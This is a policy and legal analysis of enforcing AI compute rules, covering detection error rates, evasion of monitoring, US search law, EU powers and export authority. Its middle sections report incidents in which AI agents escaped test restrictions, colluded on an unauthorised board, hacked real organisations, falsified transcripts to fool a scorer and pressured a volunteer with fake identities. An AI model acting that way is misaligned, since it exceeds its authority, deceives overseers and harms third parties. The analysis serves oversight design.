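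The number of errors also depends on how the enforcer combines the checks. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that independent methods together detect more breaches than one alone, which is true if an alarm from either is enough. In the example, that rule would miss almost no breaches but would wrongly flag 965 sites. Requiring both alarms would wrongly flag only 25 sites but would miss 10 breaches, compared with 5 for a single check.

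The weaker the evidence, the milder and easier to reverse the response should be:

| Evidence | Sites flagged | Share in breach | Breaches missed | What it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 590 | 16% | 5 | An inquiry, such as a request for records |
| Two independent alarms | 115 | 78% | 10 | An inspection |
| Three independent alarms | 87 | 99% | 14 | An urgent inspection, or a temporary shutdown if waiting would be dangerous |
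| A breach that inspectors have confirmed | Depends on the inspection | Close to 100% | Depends on the inspection | A lasting shutdown |

At four hours each, 590 inquiries would take one officer more than a year, but they would do little harm to the 495 innocent operators. Shutting down all 590 sites would stop the work of all 495.

Arms control already includes steps between an inquiry and a sanction. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency responds to some ambiguous findings by recounting a facility's nuclear material, which is slow and expensive but leaves the facility intact. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes "challenge inspections" modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which let one member country demand an inspection of a site in another.

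An enforcer should shut a site down before inspecting it only if the expected harm of waiting exceeds the expected harm of closing a lawful site. If *C* is the harm done by closing a lawful site and *H* is the harm a site in breach would do before inspectors arrive, the probability of a breach has to be greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*). This threshold is 50 per cent when *C* and *H* are equal, and 98 per cent when *C* is 50 times *H*. An unlicensed rental does little extra harm in a week, so it would rarely justify closing a site before inspection, but the last days of a training run that might produce a dangerous model could justify it.

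### How targets adapt

An operator that expects monitoring can divide its work among sites or companies, move it to a country with weaker enforcement, or make it resemble a permitted use. Evasion lowers the detection rate but not the number of false alarms, because compliant operators have no reason to do any of this. Rahman and Tajdari's workload classifier caught only 43 per cent of the workloads whose disguises were hardest to detect. At that rate, the system in the example would raise 538 alarms, of which only 43 (8 per cent) would be correct.

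Dividing a large training run among data centres is getting easier. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of, say, 5,000 chips could carry one out together, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

Better algorithms make a fixed compute threshold less effective even if nobody cheats. If they help as much as doubling compute every nine months, then after three years a developer needs only a sixteenth of the compute to reach the same capability. The 750 H100s that would take 386 days to perform 10^25 operations could then train an equally capable model in about 24 days. That would take about 6 × 10^23 operations, far below the European threshold.

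A government can lower the threshold to keep up, but it then has many more sites to check. The 2023 estimate puts only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. A detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of sites would produce at most about 66 false alarms among those, but up to 1,500 among the sites above 0.1 MW. Experts also disagree on where to set the initial threshold. In the proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the prohibited amount of training compute ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

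Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking each chip from the factory is more robust than searching for hidden sites, because a lower threshold does not make a known chip harder to monitor. But tracking new AI chips does not locate existing ones, and they estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of those have no known owner.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and, without human direction, broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

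Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined anyway, mainly to help the group learn how to fool the program that scored the test.

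Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched its own records and found that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. When there were signs that the targets were real, Opus 4.7 continued its attack, Mythos 5 concluded that it was still in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

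The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

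Anthropic found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. In most of the runs Anthropic reviewed, nothing had gone wrong with the setup, whereas AISI gave its agents open internet access and a hard task that it had sometimes misconfigured. Neither rate predicts how often an enforcement agent would exceed its authority.

Other cases came to light later. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta have acknowledged similar incidents, which they traced to misconfigured tests. An OpenAI agent bypassed controls on an Australian Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files but no patient records, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent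 activity* reports that by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases.

### An agent with investigative powers

An enforcement agent would have a goal, access to other people's records and limits on where it may look. The incidents suggest that an agent is most likely to ignore such limits when it cannot reach its goal within them. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

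An instruction to "find the breach" would be just as impossible to carry out at the 9,900 of the 10,000 sites in the example where there is no breach. An agent rewarded only for finding breaches would have a reason to keep searching in places it is not allowed to enter. Its developer should therefore reward a correct report of "no breach found" as much as a correct accusation, and let the agent stop when it needs access it does not have.

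An agent can also exceed its authority by mistake. In one of Anthropic's exercises, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs the model attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An enforcement agent that matches company names across registers could make the same mistake and search an innocent firm.

The agents in these tests had orders to hack something, and the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers' models have. An agent that searches suspects' computers might need orders and tools for breaking into a data centre, while one that only reads customs declarations has neither. AISI concludes that containment should not depend on a model staying within its limits. An enforcer following this advice would give the agent access only to the systems that an official has approved for a particular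 case, and block everything else with separate software that the agent cannot change.

### Judging its own developer

The most capable models come from a few companies that are also among the largest users of AI chips. If a regulator builds its enforcer on one of these models, it relies on one company's product to inspect that company and its rivals. That company chooses the model's training data and what the training rewards, and may be able to update the model later. It could deliberately make the model lenient towards the company or strict with competitors. A bias could also arise by accident, for instance if the training material presents the company's practices as normal.

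The 2026 incidents did not involve a model judging its developer, so they do not measure this bias, but they give some reason to doubt that one AI agent would report another. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in. However, those agents shared a goal, which an inspector and its target would not.

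A company can also shape an inquiry by controlling the evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation and limited it to roughly the week of the breach. This excluded a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Rep. Casar complained in a September letter that OpenAI had still not released the logs he had requested (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

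A regulator can test whether a model favours its developer by giving it the same evidence several times, changing only the suspect's name from the developer to a rival and then to an invented company. The verdict should not change. This test would miss a bias that depends on recognising the developer's code, so the regulator should also compare verdicts from models made by different companies. The regulator should store a fixed copy of the model it has tested, so that the developer cannot alter it before an inspection.

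### The comparison with human inspectors

Human inspectors are few, they make mistakes too, and smugglers can bribe or threaten them. People also dismiss true alarms. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face followed two weeks later.

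Software can examine far more evidence than people can. Anthropic began its review of 141,006 runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. A person spending ten minutes on each run would have needed about 23,500 hours. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

An AI system can also keep a complete record of its work, and an auditor can repeat the analysis with the same model and evidence, which is impossible with a human inspector's judgement. But the record is useful only if the agent cannot alter it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer rather than people, but an auditor would have read the same false entries. A separate system should therefore log what an enforcement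 agent actually does, and outsiders must be able to read that log.

A document that misleads one copy of an AI model will probably mislead every copy, whereas a smuggler who bribes a human inspector corrupts only that inspector. Governments have already made automated decisions that repeated one error across thousands of cases. A human official can also refuse an improper order, and a comparison of error rates does not account for that safeguard.

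The case for using AI is strongest for sorting records, where there is too much material for people to review and an official can check the result. Letting an agent act alone inside someone else's systems has the weakest case. In AISI's most serious case, a person recognised the malicious code and rejected it.

A fair test would give the same cases to inspectors working alone, an AI system working alone, and inspectors using the AI system. Cooperating operators would have to stage some breaches, because random inspections would find too few of the breaches that a detector misses. In the example, there are 5 missed breaches among 9,410 unflagged sites, so inspectors would have to visit about 1,900 of those sites to expect to find one. A separate team would try to evade detection over several rounds so that it could learn from its failures.

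The testers would record missed breaches, false alarms, costs and every action outside the permitted scope. Measuring rare overreach requires the largest sample. If an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without exceeding its authority, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 23,500, the rate in Anthropic's review, would take about 70,000 such runs. An agent might still behave differently if it recognised that cases were real. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, so a trial should end with supervised work on real cases.

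Each instance of overreach would also need an independent investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to establish whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Public disclosures rarely contain enough detail for this. Manifold Security examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12 per cent identified the exact model and version.

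## What the state may inspect

An inspector, whether an official or an AI system, needs a legal right to see the evidence. In the United States, the main limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". The First Amendment, which protects free speech, also restricts what the government can make a company report or build. The European Union has given the European Commission specific powers over developers of general-purpose models, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights limits how the Commission may use those powers.

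The Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners' property abroad, so to illustrate the American rules, suppose the Malaysian operator's data centre is in Virginia instead. BIS wants to know three things about a customer that rents 1,000 of the operator's H100s: how much compute it has used in total, where the chips are, and what its encrypted training run contains.

### Searches and records that others hold

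Under the Fourth Amendment, officials carry out a search if they intrude on someone's property to get information or invade an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The amendment bans only unreasonable searches. Officials looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the place holds evidence of a crime, and the warrant must say precisely what officials may search.

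For decades, officials could avoid the warrant requirement by getting records from the company that held them. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily shown them to the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, to the telephone numbers a person dials. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend the doctrine to seven days of records showing which phone masts a suspect's mobile had connected to. Those records revealed far more about his life than bank slips would, and he could hardly avoid creating them.

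On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a credit union robbery had obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, and the police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, including Okello Chatrie. Five justices held that obtaining his location data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours and Google stored it. Justice Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's property. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

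The majority compared location records with emails, photographs and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A training dataset in a rented cluster fits that description well. The Court did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, and it again contrasted location data with bank records and dialled numbers. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* nevertheless claims that the Court discarded the third-party doctrine for services that store such material. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points out that before the ruling, Pennsylvania's highest court had held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

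These cases may also protect a company less than they protect a person. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* rest on what someone's movements reveal about their family, health, politics and religion. The Supreme Court said in 1950 that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals, though officials still generally need a warrant to enter the private parts of a commercial building.

### Inspections without suspicion

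Enforcing compute rules requires routine checks as well as criminal investigations. American law does not require inspectors to have evidence against an operator before every visit, which would rule out random sampling of sites or logs. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) and *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court let judges approve routine inspections if the agency had chosen the site under a neutral plan. With authority from Congress, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could randomly select from all data centres with more than 750 H100s and ask a judge for a warrant to inspect each one selected.

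Inspectors need no warrant for a few "closely regulated" businesses. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a police inspection of a vehicle junkyard under a state law aimed at car theft. It set three conditions: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must give owners notice of inspections and limit their time, place and scope.

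*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) kept the exception narrow. The city had let police examine hotel guest registers on demand and punished owners who refused. The Court struck that rule down, noting that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Other businesses must have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they face a penalty. An agency can meet this requirement by issuing an administrative subpoena, an order to produce records that the recipient can challenge in court.

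The government could argue that AI chips should be treated like guns, because exporters need licences and a dangerous model could do great harm. But cloud computing has no long history of close regulation, and most data centres run ordinary business software. A court would probably reject the comparison today, though it would be stronger if a statute licensed large AI clusters and provided for regular inspections. Even then, *Burger* would mainly weaken the operator's claim to privacy, because the operator in Virginia does not own its customer's model the way a junkyard owner owns his stock of wrecks.

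### Compute, location and contents

The operator needs to know the customer's total compute to send a bill, so the figure is much like a bank's record of a transaction. BIS could probably demand it through a reporting rule or a subpoena without searching the customer.

The concern about people's movements in *Chatrie* has little force for chip location, because tracking an H100 in a rack does not reveal where anyone goes. The operator's property rights matter more. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Court held that police carried out a search by attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car. A law that forced operators to install tracking firmware on chips they already owned might look similar. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), agents hid a radio beeper in a can of ether before the suspects received it. The Court held that handing over the can was not a search, but that tracking it inside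 a house was. The Chip Security Act would allow Commerce to require that chips come with a tracking mechanism. Such chips are closer to *Karo* than to *Jones* because the tracker is in place before the operator receives them, and they would be tracked in a data centre rather than a house.

The contents of the training run have the most protection, because they are the customer's own papers or the nearest digital equivalent.

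| Request | Probable position after *Chatrie* | Safest way to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Not a search of the customer | Reporting rule, or a subpoena the operator can challenge |
| Chip location | Probably not a search if the mechanism came with the chip; unsettled for a forced update | Condition of sale, or an inspection with a warrant |
| Contents of an encrypted run | Probably a search | Warrant, or an order to the customer itself |

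Subpoenas have traditionally not required probable cause, but it is uncertain how far that still holds for sensitive records. Kerr (2018), in *Does Carpenter Revolutionize the Law of Subpoenas?*, noted that some commentators expected *Carpenter* to transform the practice. In *Chatrie*, the majority again rejected the dissent's view that an order to produce documents is never a search.

### Lu's argument about encrypted training runs

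*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) argues that whether a monitoring rule is lawful depends on what it makes cloud firms look at. The article predates *Chatrie*, which strengthens some of its premises more than others.

**The state may inspect objective usage figures.** Lu compares them to dialled numbers, which a phone company records for its own purposes. She also expects a requirement to disclose them to survive a First Amendment challenge. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may make a business disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information if the duty is justified and not too burdensome. The time of a training run and the compute it used meet that test. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required a judgement about whether a model could assist cyberattacks. That requirement may fail the test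 because it calls for an opinion.

Detailed figures can reveal what a customer is doing, which weakens this premise. Rahman and Tajdari distinguished training from other work using chip readings taken once a second. The phone-mast records in *Carpenter* were business records too, and the Court protected them because of what they revealed. A monthly total is therefore much safer legally than a continuous log of power draw. *Zauderer* also fits poorly because it concerned a lawyer's advertising, not reports to a regulator. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. But a count of operations expresses no opinion, so Lu's conclusion probably holds even if a court uses another test.

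**Lu argues that requiring cloud firms to inspect customers' training runs would make the firms government agents under the Fourth Amendment.** The amendment does not restrict a private company that examines files for its own reasons. American law requires online platforms to report child abuse images they find but not to search for them, so several appeals courts have held that platforms that scan voluntarily are not government agents.

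Cloud firms could answer that they have their own reasons to look, since their terms already forbid malicious uses. One court accepted such a claim on little more than Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose. Lu replies that the leading providers have not publicly said they inspect the contents of training runs, so a practice that began after a new law would not look voluntary. Her argument has support in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), where the Supreme Court treated railways' drug tests as government action even where federal rules only permitted them, because the government had encouraged the testing. The presumption of knowledge in the November 2026 export rule also encourages suppliers to investigate. Tracing a customer's owners probably raises no difficulty, but a supplier that started reading customers' code to protect itself might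 be searching on BIS's behalf.

**Customers reasonably expect encrypted data to stay private.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer computing that keeps data sealed even during processing. Lu likens this to locking a briefcase. She also reports law professor Orin Kerr's opposing argument from 2001 that encryption resembles writing in a foreign language, which the police have always been free to translate. She replies that anyone can learn a language, but only someone with the key can read encrypted data.

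Kerr's argument works better for data the police already hold lawfully than for data they still have to obtain. *Chatrie* makes encryption less important to whether they can obtain it, because the majority described documents on a company's servers as the user's own without asking whether they were encrypted. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) had urged the Court to find that getting the location records was probably not a search of Chatrie's papers. Consent is a more serious obstacle for Lu. Some courts hold that a customer who accepts terms of service allowing inspection gives up any expectation of privacy, but others disagree. A law could require every cloud firm to include such terms, but customers could then not rent a large cluster without accepting them, so their consent would hardly be free.

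**Compelled access may therefore be an unlawful search.** Lu gives too little support for the conclusion that such a search would be unlawful. A judge can issue a warrant for a particular run if there is probable cause, and *Camara* allows routine inspections under a neutral plan. Lu discusses neither *Camara* nor *Burger*. Her argument is persuasive against a standing order to read every customer's data, but much less persuasive against targeted access.

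A warrant won't help if the operator can hand over only encrypted files. BIS could instead send its order to the customer, which has the key. American companies have no right to withhold their records on the ground that the contents would incriminate them. A shell company might ignore the order or destroy the data, but ignoring the order would at least give BIS a reason to have the operator suspend the account.

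**Ordering a provider to build a decryption tool may be compelled speech.** Courts have treated some computer code as speech since the late 1990s. Lu argues that a provider's encryption also expresses its commitment to privacy, so an order to build a way around it forces the provider to contradict that commitment. If a court agreed, the government would have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks an order for a tool that decrypted every customer's data would fail this test, because few customers train dangerous models and those who do could encrypt their work again or split it among providers.

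This is her weakest premise. The court that issued *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, the best-known decision she relies on, later withdrew it. That case and the later *Junger v. Daley* concerned academics who wanted to show their code to other people, whereas nobody reads a decryption tool for its message. If writing any required program counted as speech, carmakers could object on the same grounds to having to write software that limits emissions. Since 1994, federal law has required telephone companies to build their networks so that police can wiretap them, although it does not make a company decrypt messages for which it has no key.

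*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) recounts the closest test case. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but it found another way in before the court ruled. Congress might avoid the speech question by forbidding cloud firms to rent out large clusters that inspectors cannot examine. No one would have to write a decryption tool, but honest customers would lose the same protection.

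Lu prefers technology that reports only whether a customer complies. Bernabei and colleagues similarly want firmware on the chip not to collect training data, but they would let it collect either snapshots of the model's parameters or a signal that the run had passed a compute threshold. The signal is far less intrusive, because the parameters may be the customer's most valuable secret and tests on them can sometimes reveal what data the customer used.

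### Whether reading by an AI system is a search

An AI inspector could read the encrypted run inside a sealed environment, release a single word and then be erased. The best argument that this would not be a search comes from cases about police dogs. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that letting a dog sniff a car during a lawful stop was not a search, because the sniff could reveal only illegal drugs, and nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding those.

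The comparison fails because a training program is not contraband. The same code may be lawful for one company and unlawful for another, so the inspector has to read lawful material to tell the difference. The Court also held in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that measuring a house's heat from outside was a search, even though the image showed no intimate detail. In *Chatrie* the majority repeated that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds". Gorsuch went further and wrote that the government was searching when it compelled Google to go through Chatrie's data, before any officer saw the result. No other justice joined his opinion, and the majority's holding concerns the data the police obtained.

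Lower courts have faced a narrower version of the problem. Platforms use software to match files with known child abuse images by their hashes, often without an employee looking at the files. Lu describes a split over whether police may then open a matched file without a warrant. Two federal appeals courts have said no, because opening the file reveals more than the match did. Two others have said yes, one of them because it considered the matching reliable. None of these cases settles whether the scan itself would be a search if the government had ordered it, since the companies scanned for their own reasons.

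An AI system's judgement about a training run is also far less certain than a hash match. In the earlier example of 10,000 data centres, five alarms in six were false. If each alarm allowed an official to read the files, most of the people whose secrets were exposed would be innocent. A single alarm would probably not establish probable cause. Two independent alarms, which made a breach 78 per cent likely, probably would, though judges refuse to set a numerical threshold.

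An AI inspector can be much less intrusive than a human one for a single customer, because no official or competitor learns the code, but it may be more intrusive for customers as a whole. The ruling in *Carpenter* rested partly on the fact that following a suspect used to be expensive, so the police rarely did it. Reading code by hand is also expensive, but a government could run thousands of copies of an AI inspector at once and examine every large training run in the country, which it could never do with human experts.

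Courts can weigh both effects if they treat compelled machine reading as a search and then ask whether it was reasonable. There would be a good argument that a search is reasonable if the AI inspector answers a few fixed questions and retains nothing. A search for anything suspicious would resemble the general warrants that the Fourth Amendment was meant to abolish, even if no person ever saw the files.

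### The European Commission's powers over models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Three articles of the Act set out how it can investigate and respond:

- Under Article 91, it can request the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose.
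- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including source code.
- Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

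A developer that refuses to provide information or access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Of the three requests, the compute total is the easiest for the Commission to make, because the required documentation includes the computing resources used for training. It does not include chip location, so the Commission would have to explain why it needed that information to assess compliance. For the contents of a training run, the Act avoids much of the American difficulty by directing the request to the developer, which can read its own data, rather than to the cloud firm. But these articles give the Commission no power to make a cloud firm search for developers that have not come forward.

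The Charter protects private life, homes and communications (Article 7) and personal data (Article 8). Any limit on those rights must have a legal basis and be proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights, whose case law sets a minimum for the Charter, has extended the protection of the home to business premises. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015) that competition inspectors may enter a company's offices without a judge's prior approval if courts can fully review the inspection afterwards. Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter premises, so disputes are more likely to concern trade secrets and how much data the Commission asks for.

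European courts have ruled more directly than American ones on whether machine reading interferes with privacy. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that automated analysis of everyone's phone and internet records is in itself an interference. It allowed such screening only against a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, with review by a court or independent body. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the interference grows as a system moves from collecting messages to filtering them and then to showing them to an analyst. Both cases concerned the communications of whole populations. An evaluation of one developer's model is much narrower, but if the training data included people's messages or medical records, having an AI read them instead of an official would not by itself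 exempt the evaluation from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

It is unclear whether the Commission had used any of these powers by December 2026. The Act lets it open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before making a formal request, and the three articles do not require it to announce either. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties, so the first cases are more likely to concern newer models.

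## Whether an AI system may make the decision

An agency can act on lawful evidence of a breach only if the legislature has authorized it to impose the restriction. Lawyers dispute whether the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had that authority for the remote-access rule of November 2026. Even an agency with clear authority may have to leave the final decision to an official rather than an AI system.

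### Whether the export statute covers rented computing

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In a November 2025 rule, BIS (2025) cited section 1753 of the Act, which authorises it to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers. A transfer here is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. Section 1753 does not mention remote access.

For years BIS held that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power. It gave that advice in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", in a passage quoted by WilmerHale.

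BIS can argue that the new rule regulates chips, not rental. Whether an exporter needs a licence has long depended on what it knows about the buyer's plans, as with goods for missile or nuclear programmes. A company that ships 1,000 H100s to a data centre, knowing that a Chinese firm will use them, is exporting goods in the ordinary sense. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of its existing controls. Legal 500 interprets the rule as narrowing the 2009 position without entirely reversing it.

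The main argument against BIS comes from the Act's structure. Section 1753 covers goods and also lists activities that BIS may control only when American persons do them, such as helping with nuclear explosives, missiles or foreign military intelligence. Renting out computers is not on the list. If "transfer" already included services, Congress would have had little need for the list. Congress also passed the Act nine years after BIS published its advice on computing services, and did nothing to change that advice.

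WilmerHale notes that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently assuming that it needed a new statute. This adds to the doubt about whether BIS already has that power, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

The strength of BIS's case depends on the transaction:

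| Situation | BIS's argument | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier exports chips, knowing that the data centre will serve a Chinese company above the threshold | The licence is an ordinary condition on an export | Strong |
| An operator abroad starts to rent existing chips to such a company | The chips' end use has changed, which makes it a transfer | Arguable |
| An operator continues to serve a customer it had before the rule | The service needs a licence after 90 days | Weak |
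| An operator served such a company between 2023 and 2026 | An older rule already required a licence | Weak, especially as a basis for penalties |

The Malaysian operator, whose Chinese-owned tenant arrives in December 2026, is in the second situation. It could reply that it rented out computing power before and after the tenant arrived, and that the tenant never receives a chip. BIS's argument is somewhat stronger, because a chip's "use" can naturally mean who computes on it and for what purpose.

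That argument fails if the tenant arrived before the rule, because the chips' use does not change when the 90 days end. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift.

BIS's claim that the October 2023 rule already covered some rentals depends on the phrase "for an entity". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying in the new rule's preamble that the older control "is not, and has never been limited" to chips sent directly to Chinese companies. Even that reading would probably not cover the Malaysian tenant, which uses a quarter of the data centre's computing power, less than the half that BIS mentions.

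In the same month in 2023, however, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it was still considering how to respond to China's use of rented computing (Mondaq, *Throwing Away The Toaster*). Its May 2025 policy statement on the same problem treated the training of models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence uses (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). If most of this business already needed a licence, BIS had little reason to rely on that narrower ground. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to an agency's new reading of an old regulation that would have imposed heavy liability for past conduct without fair warning. A company facing penalties for a rental in 2024 would have a good argument that it also lacked fair warning.

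### How a court would review the rule

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. They may give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency has held it consistently since the statute was new. BIS's reading of the Export Control Reform Act is recent and departs from its earlier advice, so it would carry little weight on that test.

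Getting a court to apply that test is difficult. *Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's functions from most of that law, including its provisions on public comment and judicial review. BIS invited comments on the remote-access rule, though the statute did not require it to.

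A company can still sue on the ground that BIS acted beyond its powers. FedEx did so to challenge BIS's practice of penalising carriers that unknowingly delivered unlawful exports. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the exemption did not block the suit, but FedEx lost because it could not show that BIS had violated a clear statutory limit. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", meaning that they rarely succeed. *Loper Bright* would help a company more in a criminal prosecution, because the judge would have to interpret the Act to decide whether the company had committed a crime. The judge would also resolve serious ambiguity in the company's favour.

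Challengers could also invoke the "major questions" doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorise decisions of vast economic and political significance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency-powers statute did not let the president impose tariffs, so a connection with foreign trade does not guarantee deference. But the Export Control Reform Act is meant for deciding who may receive sensitive technology. The doctrine would threaten the rule more if BIS used the rule to regulate cloud computing in general.

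### Pending bills and state laws

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The act would let BIS regulate remote access in addition to exports, re-exports and transfers, and issue licences and penalties for it, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Baker McKenzie notes that someone must determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy for this power to apply. In June the bill's sponsor, Lawler, offered the text again for inclusion in a larger bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The amendment defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection, whether purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent.

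That definition would also close a gap in the November rule. National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover chips in American data centres, because a transfer has to take place in a foreign country. The Shenzhen company could rent any number of H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule. Under Lawler's definition, the location of the chips would not matter, because the foreign person reaches them over a network.

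The bill had not become law by mid-November. According to Lau and colleagues, lawmakers were also trying to amend the annual defence bill to include a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

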